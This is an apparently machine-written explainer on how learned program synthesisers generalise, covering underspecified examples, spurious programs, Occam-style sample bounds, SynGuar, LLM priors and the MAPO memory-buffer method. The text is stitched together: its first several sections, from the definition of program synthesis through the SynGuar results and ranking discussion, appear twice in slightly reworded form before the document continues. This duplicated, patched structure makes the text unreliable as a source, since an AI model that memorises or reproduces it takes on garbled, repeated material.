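# How learned program synthesisers generalise: memory, search and the reliability of generated code

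## What does it mean for a learned program synthesiser to generalise?

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a computer program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a question in English, a paragraph of instructions or a few worked cases. Outside formal logic, it is nearly always incomplete, defining what the program should do in some situations but not others. When the specification consists of inputs paired with the desired outputs, the task is called programming by example. A familiar case is FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column after the user has typed a couple of cells.

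A synthesiser chooses among candidate programs. To limit their number, its designers often replace a general language such as Python with a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language for one kind of task. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a DSL for lists of integers, with operations such as Sort, Reverse and Map. A three-line program in this DSL reads a list, squares every number and sorts the result, turning 5, 3, −4 into 9, 16, 25. An interpreter, the software that executes programs, runs each candidate on the example inputs to show whether its outputs match the expected ones.

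In deductive synthesis, the oldest approach, the user writes a complete specification in logic, of the form "for every input x there is an output z such that R(x, z) holds", and the system looks for a constructive proof, meaning one that shows how to build z. The steps of the proof become the program. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, work through a function that decides whether a number n is less than or equal to every element of a list. The proof goes by induction on the list. For the empty list the condition holds trivially, so the program returns true. For a list with first element h and remainder t, the condition holds exactly when n ≤ h and n is less than or equal to every element of t. The comparison with h becomes an if-statement, and the claim about t becomes a recursive call. The resulting program is correct for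 every list, including those nobody tested. However, Arnania and colleagues judge that the specification is often as hard to write as the code, and for complex software a person has to guide the proof.

Learned synthesis gives up the proof and proposes a likely program. Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, set out the standard form. A policy is a model that gives a probability to each next token of a program, in view of the specification x and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole program a:

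π(a | x) = π(a₁ | x) · π(a₂ | a₁, x) · π(a₃ | a₁, a₂, x) · …

One complete sequence of such choices is a trajectory. The interpreter runs the finished program, which receives a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the output equals the right answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes programs that earn reward more probable. MAPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, does this with the help of a memory of programs that worked. The training data need contain only questions and answers, not correct programs. But the procedure proves nothing about the resulting program, so its value depends on how far success on the cases it was run on carries over to others.

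### Three things that can carry over

People use "generalise" for at least three achievements here, and success at one of them is weak evidence for the others.

A synthesised program can generalise to new inputs. For example, a program synthesised from five lists and their sorted versions generalises if it also sorts a sixth list. The synthesiser plays no part in this test, since the program is already written.

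A synthesiser can generalise by solving new tasks that resemble its training tasks. Suppose a policy has learned from thousands of questions about tables, such as "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" for a table of races. It is then given a table of films and asked which one earned the most in 1994. The table and question are new, but the program follows a familiar pattern of keeping some rows, finding the extreme one and reading off a column. Most reported test scores measure this kind of generalisation, because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets.

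A synthesiser can also generalise to kinds of program absent from its training, but a random split reveals very little about this ability. Shi and colleagues test for it by controlling what goes into the training set. In one of their five designs, the operations of the DSL are divided into groups. The training programs combine operations only within a group, and the test programs mix the groups. They compare this to a model whose training programs each used either TensorFlow or NumPy (two numerical libraries for Python) and which must now write code that uses both. In another design, the training programs have at most n steps and the test programs have at least n + 1. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ in a stated way from the training problems. Success counts as compositional generalisation when the solution combines known parts in ways that training never contained.

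### Why a few examples do not settle the program

A specification might consist of two input-output pairs, in which the list 3, 1, 2 should give 3 and the list 2, 1 should give 2. The user may want a program that returns the largest element, but at least three other very short programs also fit both pairs. The last column shows what each program returns for a list outside the specification.

| Program | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 7, 4, 2 |
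|---|---|---|---|
| largest element | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| first element | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| length of the list | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| last element plus one | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The two pairs do not distinguish these programs, and a third may or may not help. If the user adds 1, 7, 4, 2 with the answer 7, only the program that returns the largest element fits all three pairs, but all four programs still fit if the user instead adds 4, 1, 2, 3 with the answer 4.

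Specifications in words have the same gap in a less obvious form. Liang and colleagues give the example of a policy that answers the question "what is two times two" with the program 2 + 2. The program returns 4, which is correct, so the policy receives a reward of 1. Such a program is called spurious because it gives the right answer on the cases checked, but for the wrong reason. Training on that reward strengthens a link between "times" and addition, which leads the policy to answer "three times two" with 5.

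Real datasets contain many such programs. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) examines the race question above, whose answer in the paper's table is Thailand. A correct program keeps the rows with a first place, takes the last of them and returns its venue. One spurious program returns the venue of the row with the largest time, which is also Thailand because that row records a relay, and a relay takes longer than a 400-metre race. Another takes the year in the bottom row, subtracts one and returns the venue for that year. Both can return the wrong answer when the table changes. Pasupat and Liang therefore altered the tables, paid crowdworkers to answer the questions on the altered versions, and could use those answers to rule out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

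Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, used a harder dataset in which several consecutive instructions move people or objects. They found on average at least 1,600 programs per training example that reached the right final state, but almost none of them captured what the instructions meant. Choosing the shortest program that fits can fail, as one of their examples shows. The instruction is that the man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program identifies a person by his hat and a position by someone else's shirt. A shorter, spurious program moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1, which has the same effect in that scene. An untrained policy that gives all next tokens about equal probability makes the problem worse, because a long program requires more correct choices. In the case that Guu and colleagues illustrate, the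 short spurious program starts with about a hundred times the probability of the correct one.

### How many examples would be enough

Learning theory has an answer for a synthesiser that has no preference at all and returns any candidate that fits. It goes back to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*. The guarantee holds if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of examples, and |H| is the size of H, the finite set of programs that the synthesiser could return. The tolerated error rate, ε, is the largest acceptable fraction of new inputs on which the returned program is wrong. The tolerated chance that the guarantee fails because the examples happen to be uninformative is δ.

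Kearns and Vazirani prove the bound in a paragraph of their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. A program counts as bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad program fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad programs, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this chance is at most δ whenever |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ, and solving for m gives the bound.

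Now suppose the synthesiser chooses among 2²⁰ programs, roughly a million, with ε = δ = 0.05. Then ln |H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum is 16.86, and dividing by 0.05 gives 337.2, so 338 examples suffice. Doubling the number of programs adds only about 14 examples. With just three examples, however, the bound is useless, because the same formula limits the error rate to 5.6 and no error rate can exceed 1. Three examples are too few because many bad programs can fit them by chance. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs has a one in eight chance of fitting three random examples, so if nearly all of the million programs were that bad, about 131,000 of them would fit all three.

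In *SynGuar*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) measured this for string-editing programs. Their running task is to separate the first four words of a text with commas. After one example, about 10⁴² programs in the DSL still fit; after four, about 300,000; and after twelve, 18. With two examples, the synthesiser returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because in both examples the first separator happened to come after two characters. Even after twelve examples, nothing justifies choosing one of the 18 remaining programs over another. For an error rate of 5% with 98% confidence, the bound requires another 137 examples, 149 in all. Across 16 such tasks, the synthesiser found the right program in 14 when it drew as many examples as the bound required (197 on average), and in none when it had four random ones. On a second benchmark, with a different synthesiser,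 the gap was smaller, 53 of 59 tasks against 36. The bound is cautious because it covers the worst program that fits, and fewer examples may be enough on a given task.

Spreadsheet users will not supply 197 examples. A system that works from three therefore needs a way to rank the programs that fit them, and the ranking has to come from outside the examples. Designers can build it in, by leaving operations out of the DSL or by scoring some programs above others, or a model can learn it from earlier tasks. No ranking works well for every task. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) proves a version of this for synthesisers that propose a program, receive a counterexample and try again. If the language is expressive enough, every such synthesiser has some task that it cannot learn from a given number of examples, however well they are chosen, but that a synthesiser with a different ranking can.

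## What does it mean for a learned program synthesiser to generalise?

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a computer program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a question in English, a paragraph of instructions or a few worked examples. Unless it is written in formal logic, it is nearly always incomplete, because it states what the program should do in some situations but not in others. When the specification consists of inputs paired with the desired outputs, the task is called programming by example. A familiar case is FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column after the user has typed a couple of cells.

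A synthesiser chooses among candidate programs, and its designers often limit their number by using a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language for one kind of task, instead of a general language such as Python. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a DSL for lists of integers, with operations such as Sort, Reverse and Map. A three-line program in this DSL can read a list, square every number and sort the result, turning 5, 3, −4 into 9, 16, 25. An interpreter, the software that executes a program, runs each candidate on the example inputs to show whether its outputs match the expected ones.

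In deductive synthesis, the oldest approach, the user writes a complete specification in logic, of the form "for every input x there is an output z such that R(x, z) holds", and the system looks for a constructive proof, one that shows how to build z. The steps of the proof become the program. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) works through a function that decides whether a number n is less than or equal to every element of a list. The proof goes by induction on the list. For the empty list the condition holds trivially, so the program returns true. For a list with first element h and remainder t, the condition holds exactly when n ≤ h and n is less than or equal to every element of t. The comparison with h becomes an if-statement, and the claim about t becomes a recursive call. The resulting program is correct for every list,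 including those nobody tested. However, Arnania and colleagues consider the specification often as hard to write as the code itself, and for complex software a person has to guide the proof.

Learned synthesis gives up the proof and proposes a likely program. Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, set out the standard form. A policy is a model that gives a probability to each next token of a program, in view of the specification x and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole program a:

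π(a | x) = π(a₁ | x) · π(a₂ | a₁, x) · π(a₃ | a₁, a₂, x) · …

A complete sequence of such choices is a trajectory. The interpreter runs the finished program, which receives a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the output equals the right answer and 0 otherwise. Training then shifts probability towards programs that earn reward. MAPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, does this using a memory of programs that worked. The training data only needs questions and answers, not correct programs. But the procedure doesn't prove anything about the resulting program, so the program's value depends on how well its success on the cases tried carries over to others.

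### Three things that can carry over

People use "generalise" for at least three achievements here, and success at one of them is weak evidence for the others.

A finished program generalises if it works on new inputs. For example, a synthesiser might write a program from five lists and their sorted versions, and that program generalises if it also sorts a sixth list. Whether it does depends on the program alone, because the synthesiser is not involved in running it.

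A synthesiser can generalise by solving new tasks that resemble its training tasks. Suppose it has learned from thousands of questions about tables, such as "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" over a table of races, and is then given a table of films and asked which one earned the most in 1994. The table and question are new, but the program follows a familiar pattern of keeping some rows, finding the extreme one and reading a value from one of its columns. Ordinary test scores measure this kind of generalisation, because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts.

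A synthesiser can also write programs of a kind absent from its training, but a random split reveals very little about this ability. An out-of-distribution test measures it by using problems that differ in a stated way from the training problems. Shi and colleagues build such tests by controlling what goes into the training set. In one of their five designs, the operations of the DSL fall into groups, the training programs combine operations only within a group, and the test programs mix the groups. They compare this to a model whose training code used either TensorFlow or NumPy (two numerical libraries for Python) and which must now write code that uses both. In another design, the training programs have at most n steps and the test programs have at least n + 1. Success counts as compositional generalisation when the solution combines known parts in ways that training never contained.

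### Why a few examples do not settle the program

A specification might contain two input-output pairs, where the list 3, 1, 2 should give 3 and the list 2, 1 should give 2. The user may want the largest element, but at least three other very short programs fit just as well. The last column shows what the programs return for a list outside the specification.

| Program | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 7, 4, 2 |
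|---|---|---|---|
| largest element | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| first element | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| length of the list | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| last element plus one | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Two pairs do not contain enough information to separate these programs, and a third may or may not help. If the user adds the input 1, 7, 4, 2 with the answer 7, only the program that returns the largest element still fits the examples. All four programs still fit if the user instead adds 4, 1, 2, 3 with the answer 4.

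Specifications in words have the same gap, though it is less obvious. Liang and colleagues give the example of a policy that answers the question "what is two times two" with the program 2 + 2. The program returns 4, which is the correct answer, so the policy receives a reward of 1. Such a program is spurious, meaning that it gives the right answer on the cases checked but for the wrong reason. Training on that reward strengthens a link between "times" and addition, which leads the policy to answer "three times two" with 5.

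Such programs are common in real datasets. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, examine the race question above, whose answer in their table is Thailand. A correct program keeps the rows with a first place, takes the last of them and returns its venue. One spurious program returns the venue of the row with the largest time, which is also Thailand because that row records a relay, which takes longer than a 400-metre race. Another takes the year in the bottom row, subtracts one and returns the venue for that year. Both can fail when the table changes. To filter out spurious programs, Pasupat and Liang altered the tables and had crowdworkers answer the questions again on a selection of the altered versions. The new answers let them rule out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

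On another dataset, where several instructions in a row move people or objects about, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, found an average of at least 1,600 programs per training example that reached the right final state. Almost none of them captured what the instructions meant. One of their examples also counts against always choosing the shortest program that fits. The instruction is that the man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program identifies a person by his hat and a position by someone else's shirt. A shorter, spurious program moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1, which has the same effect in that scene. An untrained policy that treats all next tokens as about equally likely favours the shorter program, since a longer one requires more correct choices. In the case Guu and colleagues illustrate, the short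 spurious program starts with about a hundred times the probability of the correct one.

### How many examples would be enough

Learning theory has an answer for a synthesiser that has no preference at all and returns any candidate that fits. It goes back to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*. The guarantee holds if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of examples, H is the finite set of programs that the synthesiser could return, and |H| is its size. The tolerated error rate ε is the largest fraction of new inputs on which the returned program may be wrong, and δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails because the examples happened to be uninformative.

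Kearns and Vazirani prove the bound in one paragraph of their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. Here, a program is "bad" if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad program fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad programs, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this chance is at most δ whenever |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ, and solving for m gives the bound.

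Now suppose the synthesiser chooses among 2²⁰ programs, roughly a million, with ε = δ = 0.05. Then ln |H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives 337.2, so 338 examples suffice. Doubling H requires only about 14 more. But the bound is useless for a system that receives three examples, because with m = 3 the same formula limits the error rate to 5.6, and no error rate exceeds 1. Three examples are too few to rule out most bad programs reliably. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs still fits three random examples one time in eight, so if nearly all of the million programs were that bad, about 131,000 of them would fit all three.

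*SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) measured this for string-editing programs. Its running task is to separate the first four words of a text with commas. After one example, about 10⁴² programs in the DSL still fit; after four, about 300,000; and after twelve, only 18. With two examples, the synthesiser returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because in both examples the first separator happened to come after two characters. Even after twelve examples, the data give no reason to choose one of the 18 remaining programs over another. For an error rate of 5% with 98% confidence, the bound requires another 137 examples, 149 in all. Across 16 tasks of this type, the synthesiser found the right program in 14 when it drew as many examples as the bound required (197 on average), and in none when it had four random ones. On a second benchmark, with a different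 synthesiser, the gap was smaller, at 53 of 59 tasks against 36. The bound is cautious because it covers the worst program that fits, and an actual synthesiser may do better.

### Where the preference comes from

Spreadsheet users will not supply 197 examples. Systems that work from three need a way to rank the programs that fit them, and the ranking has to come from outside the examples. Designers can build it in by leaving operations out of the DSL or by scoring some programs above others, or a model can learn it from earlier tasks. No ranking works for every task. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) proves a version of this for synthesisers that propose a program, receive a counterexample and try again. If the language is expressive enough, every such synthesiser has some task that it cannot learn from m examples, even if the examples are chosen to help, but that a synthesiser with a different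 ranking can.

The Occam's razor bound supports the traditional preference for short programs less than its name suggests. The proof does not refer to length, and short programs benefit only because there are few of them. A list of a million long programs, fixed in advance, needs the same 338 examples. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) takes up the ongoing dispute over whether results of this kind give any reason to expect simpler hypotheses to be right.

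A large language model supplies a different preference, learned from code that people wrote. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this preference in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. Trying every string is impractical, since there are about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of just ten plain-text characters. They instead gave a model 100 labelled examples of a hidden yes-or-no rule, let it propose at most five Python programs, and kept the one with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. So few examples can be enough because there are only five candidates, all written before the second 100 examples are used. With |H| = 5 and ε = δ = 0.05, the Occam bound is 93 examples. The method still needs at least one of the five programs to be good.

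With OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code as it worked, the method reached 100% test accuracy on 10 of 13 rules, including whether a 100-digit number is prime. Without tools, the model reached 100% on one rule. The preference also seems to favour familiar rules. Primality tests are textbook programs, and when Singhal and colleagues added 47 to each number before testing whether it was prime, accuracy fell to 80.6%. On a rule that used the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, accuracy stayed at chance.

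Fitting the examples is much weaker evidence of generalisation when the learner chooses from a large set of candidate programs. In the same work, a small neural network was trained on 100,000 examples of a rule about whether ten hidden positions in a string hold an odd number of ones. It fitted all of them but scored only 50.7% on new strings of length 100. That many examples would guarantee a score above 99% for a learner that picks a short program fitting all of them.

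The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the examples, each independent of the rest. If no example list has more than ten elements, a program that ignores everything after the tenth can satisfy the bound and still fail on longer lists. Singhal and colleagues also gave examples of length 10 and tested on inputs of length up to 100. On two of the rules, the language model wrote programs that work at any length, while networks trained on the same examples dropped to about 50% accuracy. The bound does not cover these longer inputs. The programs succeeded on them because they stated the exact rule, which is correct for inputs from any source.

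The same condition applies when the examples are whole tasks. A score on a random split estimates success on new tasks from the same source. A test that combines groups of operations that were kept separate in training is designed to break this condition, so neither the bound nor the random-split score predicts its result.

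## How does a memory of successful programs help a policy learn to write new ones?

A policy can learn from earlier tasks which programs to prefer, but somebody has to supply the programs. This is expensive for questions about tables, because most people can read a table and write down an answer, but far fewer can write the query that computes it. Liang and colleagues therefore designed MAPO to need only questions and answers. Whenever a program returns the right answer to a training question, MAPO stores it in a memory buffer for that question so that the policy can train on it again.

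### Why sampling alone fails

The harder of the two datasets in the MAPO experiments is WikiTableQuestions, which has 18,496 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. The policy writes in a small Lisp-like DSL, with functions that filter rows, pick the row with the largest or smallest value, step to the row above or below, count, add and subtract. Each line produces a result that later lines can use. For the question "how many more passengers flew to los angeles than to saskatoon?", a trained model wrote this program:

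```
v0 = (filter_in all_rows ['saskatoon'] r.city-str)
v1 = (filter_in all_rows ['los angeles'] r.city-str)
v2 = (diff v1 v0 r.passengers-num)
```

The first two lines each find one row, and the third subtracts one passenger count from the other.

Training tries to raise the expected return. For a single question, this is the probability of each program times its reward, summed over all programs:

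O(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network that computes π. There are far too many programs to add up, so REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, works from samples. It needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ raises O fastest. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), the gradient is

∇O(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a).

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(a) ∇log π(a) over programs a drawn from the policy π, where R(a) is the reward for program a. REINFORCE estimates this gradient by drawing a few programs, running them to get their rewards, and averaging R(a) ∇log π(a) over them.

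Suppose only two programs earn a reward on some question, and the untrained policy gives them probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002. The policy will sample one of them 0.08% of the time, or once in 1,250 tries on average. The other 1,249 tries earn nothing and leave the policy unchanged, while the successful one produces a gradient estimate roughly 1,250 times larger than the true gradient. The estimates are correct on average, but each one is far off.

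Many implementations subtract a baseline, a typical reward, from each R(a) to steady the estimates. This helps little when nearly all rewards are 0, because the baseline is then close to 0 too. The policy can also forget a successful program it found by chance. It trains on other questions with the same parameters, and those updates can lower the program's probability before the policy samples it again. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, plain REINFORCE stayed below 10% accuracy.

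### The model underneath

MAPO changes the training procedure but keeps the model from *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016), which was built to answer questions from Freebase, a large public database of facts. In that model, a neural network called a sequence model reads the question and writes a program token by token, and an ordinary Lisp interpreter runs the program. The model uses an interpreter because a network that has learned to sort or add makes mistakes on inputs larger than those it trained on, while the interpreter's operations work at any size.

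The network refers to intermediate results, such as v0 and v1 in the program above, through a key-variable memory. As soon as the network closes the bracket on the first line, the interpreter runs that line and saves the resulting row as v0. The memory then pairs the name v0 with a key, a vector copied from the network's internal state at that moment. From then on, v0 is one of the tokens the network can choose, and it uses the keys to make that choice. The row itself stays in the interpreter, and the network never reads it.

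The interpreter also removes invalid tokens before the network chooses one. After an opening bracket, it allows only function names. After the function "hop", which looks up a property of some items, it allows only variables, and after the variable, only properties that those items have. On Freebase, this last check cut the average number of choices from 23,000 to fewer than 100. For a program that needs two properties, that reduces the number of combinations from about 529 million to 10,000.

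The key-variable memory is a working memory that holds the intermediate results of one program. The model needs it at test time as much as in training. MAPO's buffer is a separate store of complete programs that earned a reward on a training question, and the network does not read it while writing a program.

*Neural Symbolic Machines* already included a simple form of that store. For each training question, Liang and colleagues recorded the best program found so far, choosing the shortest if there was a tie. They then ran REINFORCE, always including the recorded program at a fixed extra weight of 0.1. On held-out Freebase questions, this raised the F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the answers, from 47.8 to 67.2. Training on the recorded programs alone gave 60.1.

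However, the fixed weight means that the policy no longer optimises expected return, because the recorded program receives 0.1 whatever its probability. The program may also be spurious. For example, a program that looks up where someone was born gives the right answer to a question about where they died if the two places are the same.

### Splitting the expected return

MAPO gives stored programs a weight that follows from the objective itself. Let B be the buffer for one question. Every program is either in B or outside it, so the expected return splits into two sums:

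O(θ) = Σ_(a in B) π(a) R(a) + Σ_(a not in B) π(a) R(a)

Write π_B for the total probability of the stored programs, which Liang and colleagues call the memory weight. Dividing the probabilities in the first sum by π_B, and those in the second by 1 − π_B, turns each set into a proper distribution that adds up to 1. With π⁺ for the distribution inside the buffer and π⁻ for the one outside,

O(θ) = π_B · E_(π⁺)[R(a)] + (1 − π_B) · E_(π⁻)[R(a)],

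where E stands for the average under the distribution in its subscript. The gradient splits in the same way:

∇O(θ) = π_B · E_(π⁺)[R(a) ∇log π(a)] + (1 − π_B) · E_(π⁻)[R(a) ∇log π(a)].

If the buffer is small, the system can compute the first average exactly by going through all the stored programs. To estimate the second, it samples from the policy and discards any program already in the buffer. The remaining samples follow π⁻ exactly, and the split neither adds a term to the expected return nor drops one, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

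The variance falls because chance now affects only the second term, which covers programs outside the buffer. In the example, the two stored programs contribute 0.0006 and 0.0002 times their gradients at every step, instead of contributing nothing 1,249 times out of 1,250. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the buffer holds every program that earns a 1, the second term is zero and there is no sampling noise. If the buffer is too large to go through, MAPO samples from it. The variance is still lower than with plain REINFORCE, much as a pollster gets a steadier estimate by fixing the numbers of urban and rural respondents in advance.

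A memory of successful programs relies on each program giving the same result every time it runs on the same table. Otherwise, the stored reward could be wrong when the policy trains on it again.

Earlier methods combined expected return with a second objective, the sum of log π(a) over the stored programs. That sum weights all of them equally, including the spurious ones. MAPO weights each stored program by its current probability, so a program that has become unlikely under the policy has little influence on the next update.

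### Clipping, and what it does to a spurious program

An exact gradient can still be too small to be useful. With a memory weight of 0.0008, the two programs in the example hardly move the policy, and a policy that starts badly stays bad. MAPO therefore sets a minimum α and replaces the memory weight with

max(π_B, α).

If α is 0.1, for example, the buffer's weight rises from 0.0008 to 0.1, a factor of 125. The term for programs outside the buffer has the remaining 0.9. The two programs in the buffer still split its weight 75 to 25, so the more likely one receives 0.075 and the other 0.025.

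Giving the stored programs a minimum total weight of α biases the gradient, because they then count for more than their probability whenever that probability is below α. Liang and colleagues found that the share of questions where the minimum applied approached zero towards the end of training, because by then the policy gave most stored sets a probability above α.

Clipping doesn't change which of the two programs is likelier. If the likelier one is spurious, three quarters of the buffer's weight goes to the wrong program from the first step, and its lead grows. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much, assuming that training can change each program's probability separately and that no other question is involved. The logarithm of each program's probability then rises in proportion to the program's share of the buffer. While both probabilities are small, 1/p₂ − 1/p₁ stays near its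 starting value of 5,000 − 1,667, or about 3,333. By the time the two programs together reach a probability of 10%, the spurious one has about 9.97% and the correct one about 0.03%. If the correct program had started ahead, these figures would be reversed.

The correct program has a better chance in real training, because all the questions share one network. The spurious program that answers the race question by picking the largest time gives the wrong venue on other tables, so the buffers for similar questions contain the correct program instead. Training on those buffers also raises the correct program's probability for the race question. Whether this is enough depends on how many similar questions there are and how much more probable the spurious program is at the start.

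### Filling the buffer

A memory buffer can't help until it contains a successful program, and a random policy wastes much of its effort generating the same programs repeatedly. MAPO's systematic exploration prevents these repeats by keeping a set of fully explored token sequences for each question. At each step, the policy may only choose a token that produces a sequence outside this set. When a program is complete, the search marks it as explored and, if it earned a reward, adds it to the buffer. When a partial program has no unexplored continuations left, the search marks that as explored too and stops.

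The set can grow to billions of sequences, so MAPO stores it in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits. Several hash functions each map a sequence to a position in the table, and MAPO stores the sequence by marking those positions. To look up a sequence, it checks whether all of that sequence's positions are marked. A lookup always finds a stored sequence, but it occasionally also finds one that was never stored, because other sequences have marked the same positions. The search then skips a program it should have tried. In return, billions of sequences fit into a few gigabytes.

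Before training, Liang and colleagues used a random policy to generate 50,000 programs per question on WikiTableQuestions. The search continues during training with the current policy. The initial search also used hand-written rules about which functions to try. It allowed counting only if the question contained "how", "many", "total" or "number", and averaging only if it contained "average". They switched the rules off for training and testing, but the claim that MAPO needs no manual feature engineering is slightly overstated, since a person used their knowledge of English to help decide what went into the buffer at the start.

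MAPO's last component speeds up training. The policy keeps changing, so the system has to recompute the probability of every stored program to sample from the buffer. MAPO splits this work among many processes called actors, which send sampled programs and their weights to a single learner that updates the network. Thirty actors made training about 20 times faster, and a run on WikiTableQuestions took about three hours. Each actor's copy of the policy may be a few steps old, so in practice the weights are slightly out of date.

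### Results in 2018

The second dataset, WikiSQL, has 80,654 questions about 24,241 tables, and its questions need simpler programs. It includes a correct SQL query for each question, but MAPO does not use them. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs on the development sets, which researchers use for tuning. These and all the other 2018 and 2019 scores in this section are of historical interest only.

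| Training method | WikiTableQuestions (%) | WikiSQL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, without a buffer | under 10 | under 10 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | 36.8 | 70.1 |
| Hard EM | 39.3 | 70.2 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 39.7 | 70.7 |
| MAPO | 42.3 | 72.2 |
| MAPO without systematic exploration | under 10 | under 10 |
| MAPO without clipping | under 10 | under 10 |

Iterative maximum likelihood, hard EM and maximum marginal likelihood also train on stored programs. The first weights all of them equally, the second uses only the most probable ones, and the third maximises the logarithm of their total probability. All three score within six points of MAPO, so most of MAPO's advantage over REINFORCE seems to come from having successful programs to train on, with its objective adding a few points. The two ablations, in which Liang and colleagues removed one component at a time, support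 this. Removing exploration leaves the buffer without the successful programs it needs, while removing clipping gives those programs too little weight for the policy to start learning.

Maximum marginal likelihood is the method most similar to MAPO. Its gradient for one question is the average of ∇log π(a) under π⁺, so it divides weight among the stored programs exactly as MAPO does, 75 to 25 in the example. But it gives full weight to every question with a stored program, whereas MAPO gives a question a weight of π_B, or α if that is larger. This difference may be why MAPO does better, though the experiment does not test this explanation. If a buffer contains only spurious programs, training on other questions does little to raise their probability, so MAPO gives that question a low weight and puts less pressure on the policy to fit them.

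MAPO's headline result on the WikiTableQuestions test set is 46.3%, from an ensemble of ten models, against 43.7% for the best earlier system in the comparison, by Zhang, Pasupat and Liang (2017). Single MAPO models performed about as well as that system, using a different method, and only the ensemble clearly improved on it. The best single model, which Liang and colleagues picked by its development score, reached 43.8%, a lead of 0.1 points, or about four of the 4,344 test questions. The average of five runs was 43.1%, slightly below the earlier system.

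On the WikiSQL test set, a single model trained only on answers scored 72.6%, and an ensemble of ten such models scored 74.9%. Systems trained on the correct queries scored between 59.4% and 78.5%, so training only on answers gave better results than several of these systems, but not the best one.

The test tables in WikiTableQuestions are new to the policy, and some have column names that never occur in training. MAPO also has no buffer of successful programs for a test question, so the trained policy has to generalise. It writes a program from the question and the table alone, using a beam search that keeps the five most promising partial programs at each step. Agents that look up records of earlier work while they solve a new problem use memory differently.

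The policy can handle an unfamiliar column because it represents the column's name by the average of the vectors for its words. These vectors come from a large body of text, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The network also receives the number of words in the column's name that appear in the question. A policy that has learned to subtract values in a column that matches the question can therefore do the same with a column called "passengers", even if no training table had one. However, the functions are the same as in training, so success with new columns is not evidence that the policy can write unfamiliar kinds of programs.

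### Keeping only the best programs

Some months before MAPO, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) tried a simpler remedy for forgetting in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*. Their method starts with an empty queue and a randomly initialised network. It samples programs from the network, keeps the ten best found so far in the queue, trains the network to make those ten more probable, and repeats. They chose ten as a compromise, because the network easily memorises a much smaller queue and a larger one lets in bad programs.

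The programs are written in BF, a language with eight one-character commands, and each is 100 characters long, which allows about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. Unlike MAPO's questions, these tasks give partial credit, so the reward is higher the closer the output is to the right one. This is important for a method that starts with an empty queue, because the queue can fill with programs that are wrong but closer to right than the others.

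Abolafia and colleagues ran each method 25 times on each of 26 tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers, with a limit of 20 million programs per run. With the queue, an average of 13.0 of the 25 runs per task found a program that passed all the training cases. The average was 8.6 for a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines programs, and 3.3 for REINFORCE. Combining the queue with REINFORCE gave 12.9, so adding REINFORCE to the queue made almost no difference.

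On average, only 5.7 of the 25 runs found a program that also passed held-out cases, compared with 4.3 for the genetic algorithm. Most tasks had 16 training cases, too few to rule out programs that fit by accident. When the task was to echo alternate elements of a list, all 25 runs passed the training cases but none passed the held-out ones. For reversing a list, 20 runs passed both. A program for another task was correct for lists of up to six elements, the maximum length in the training cases.

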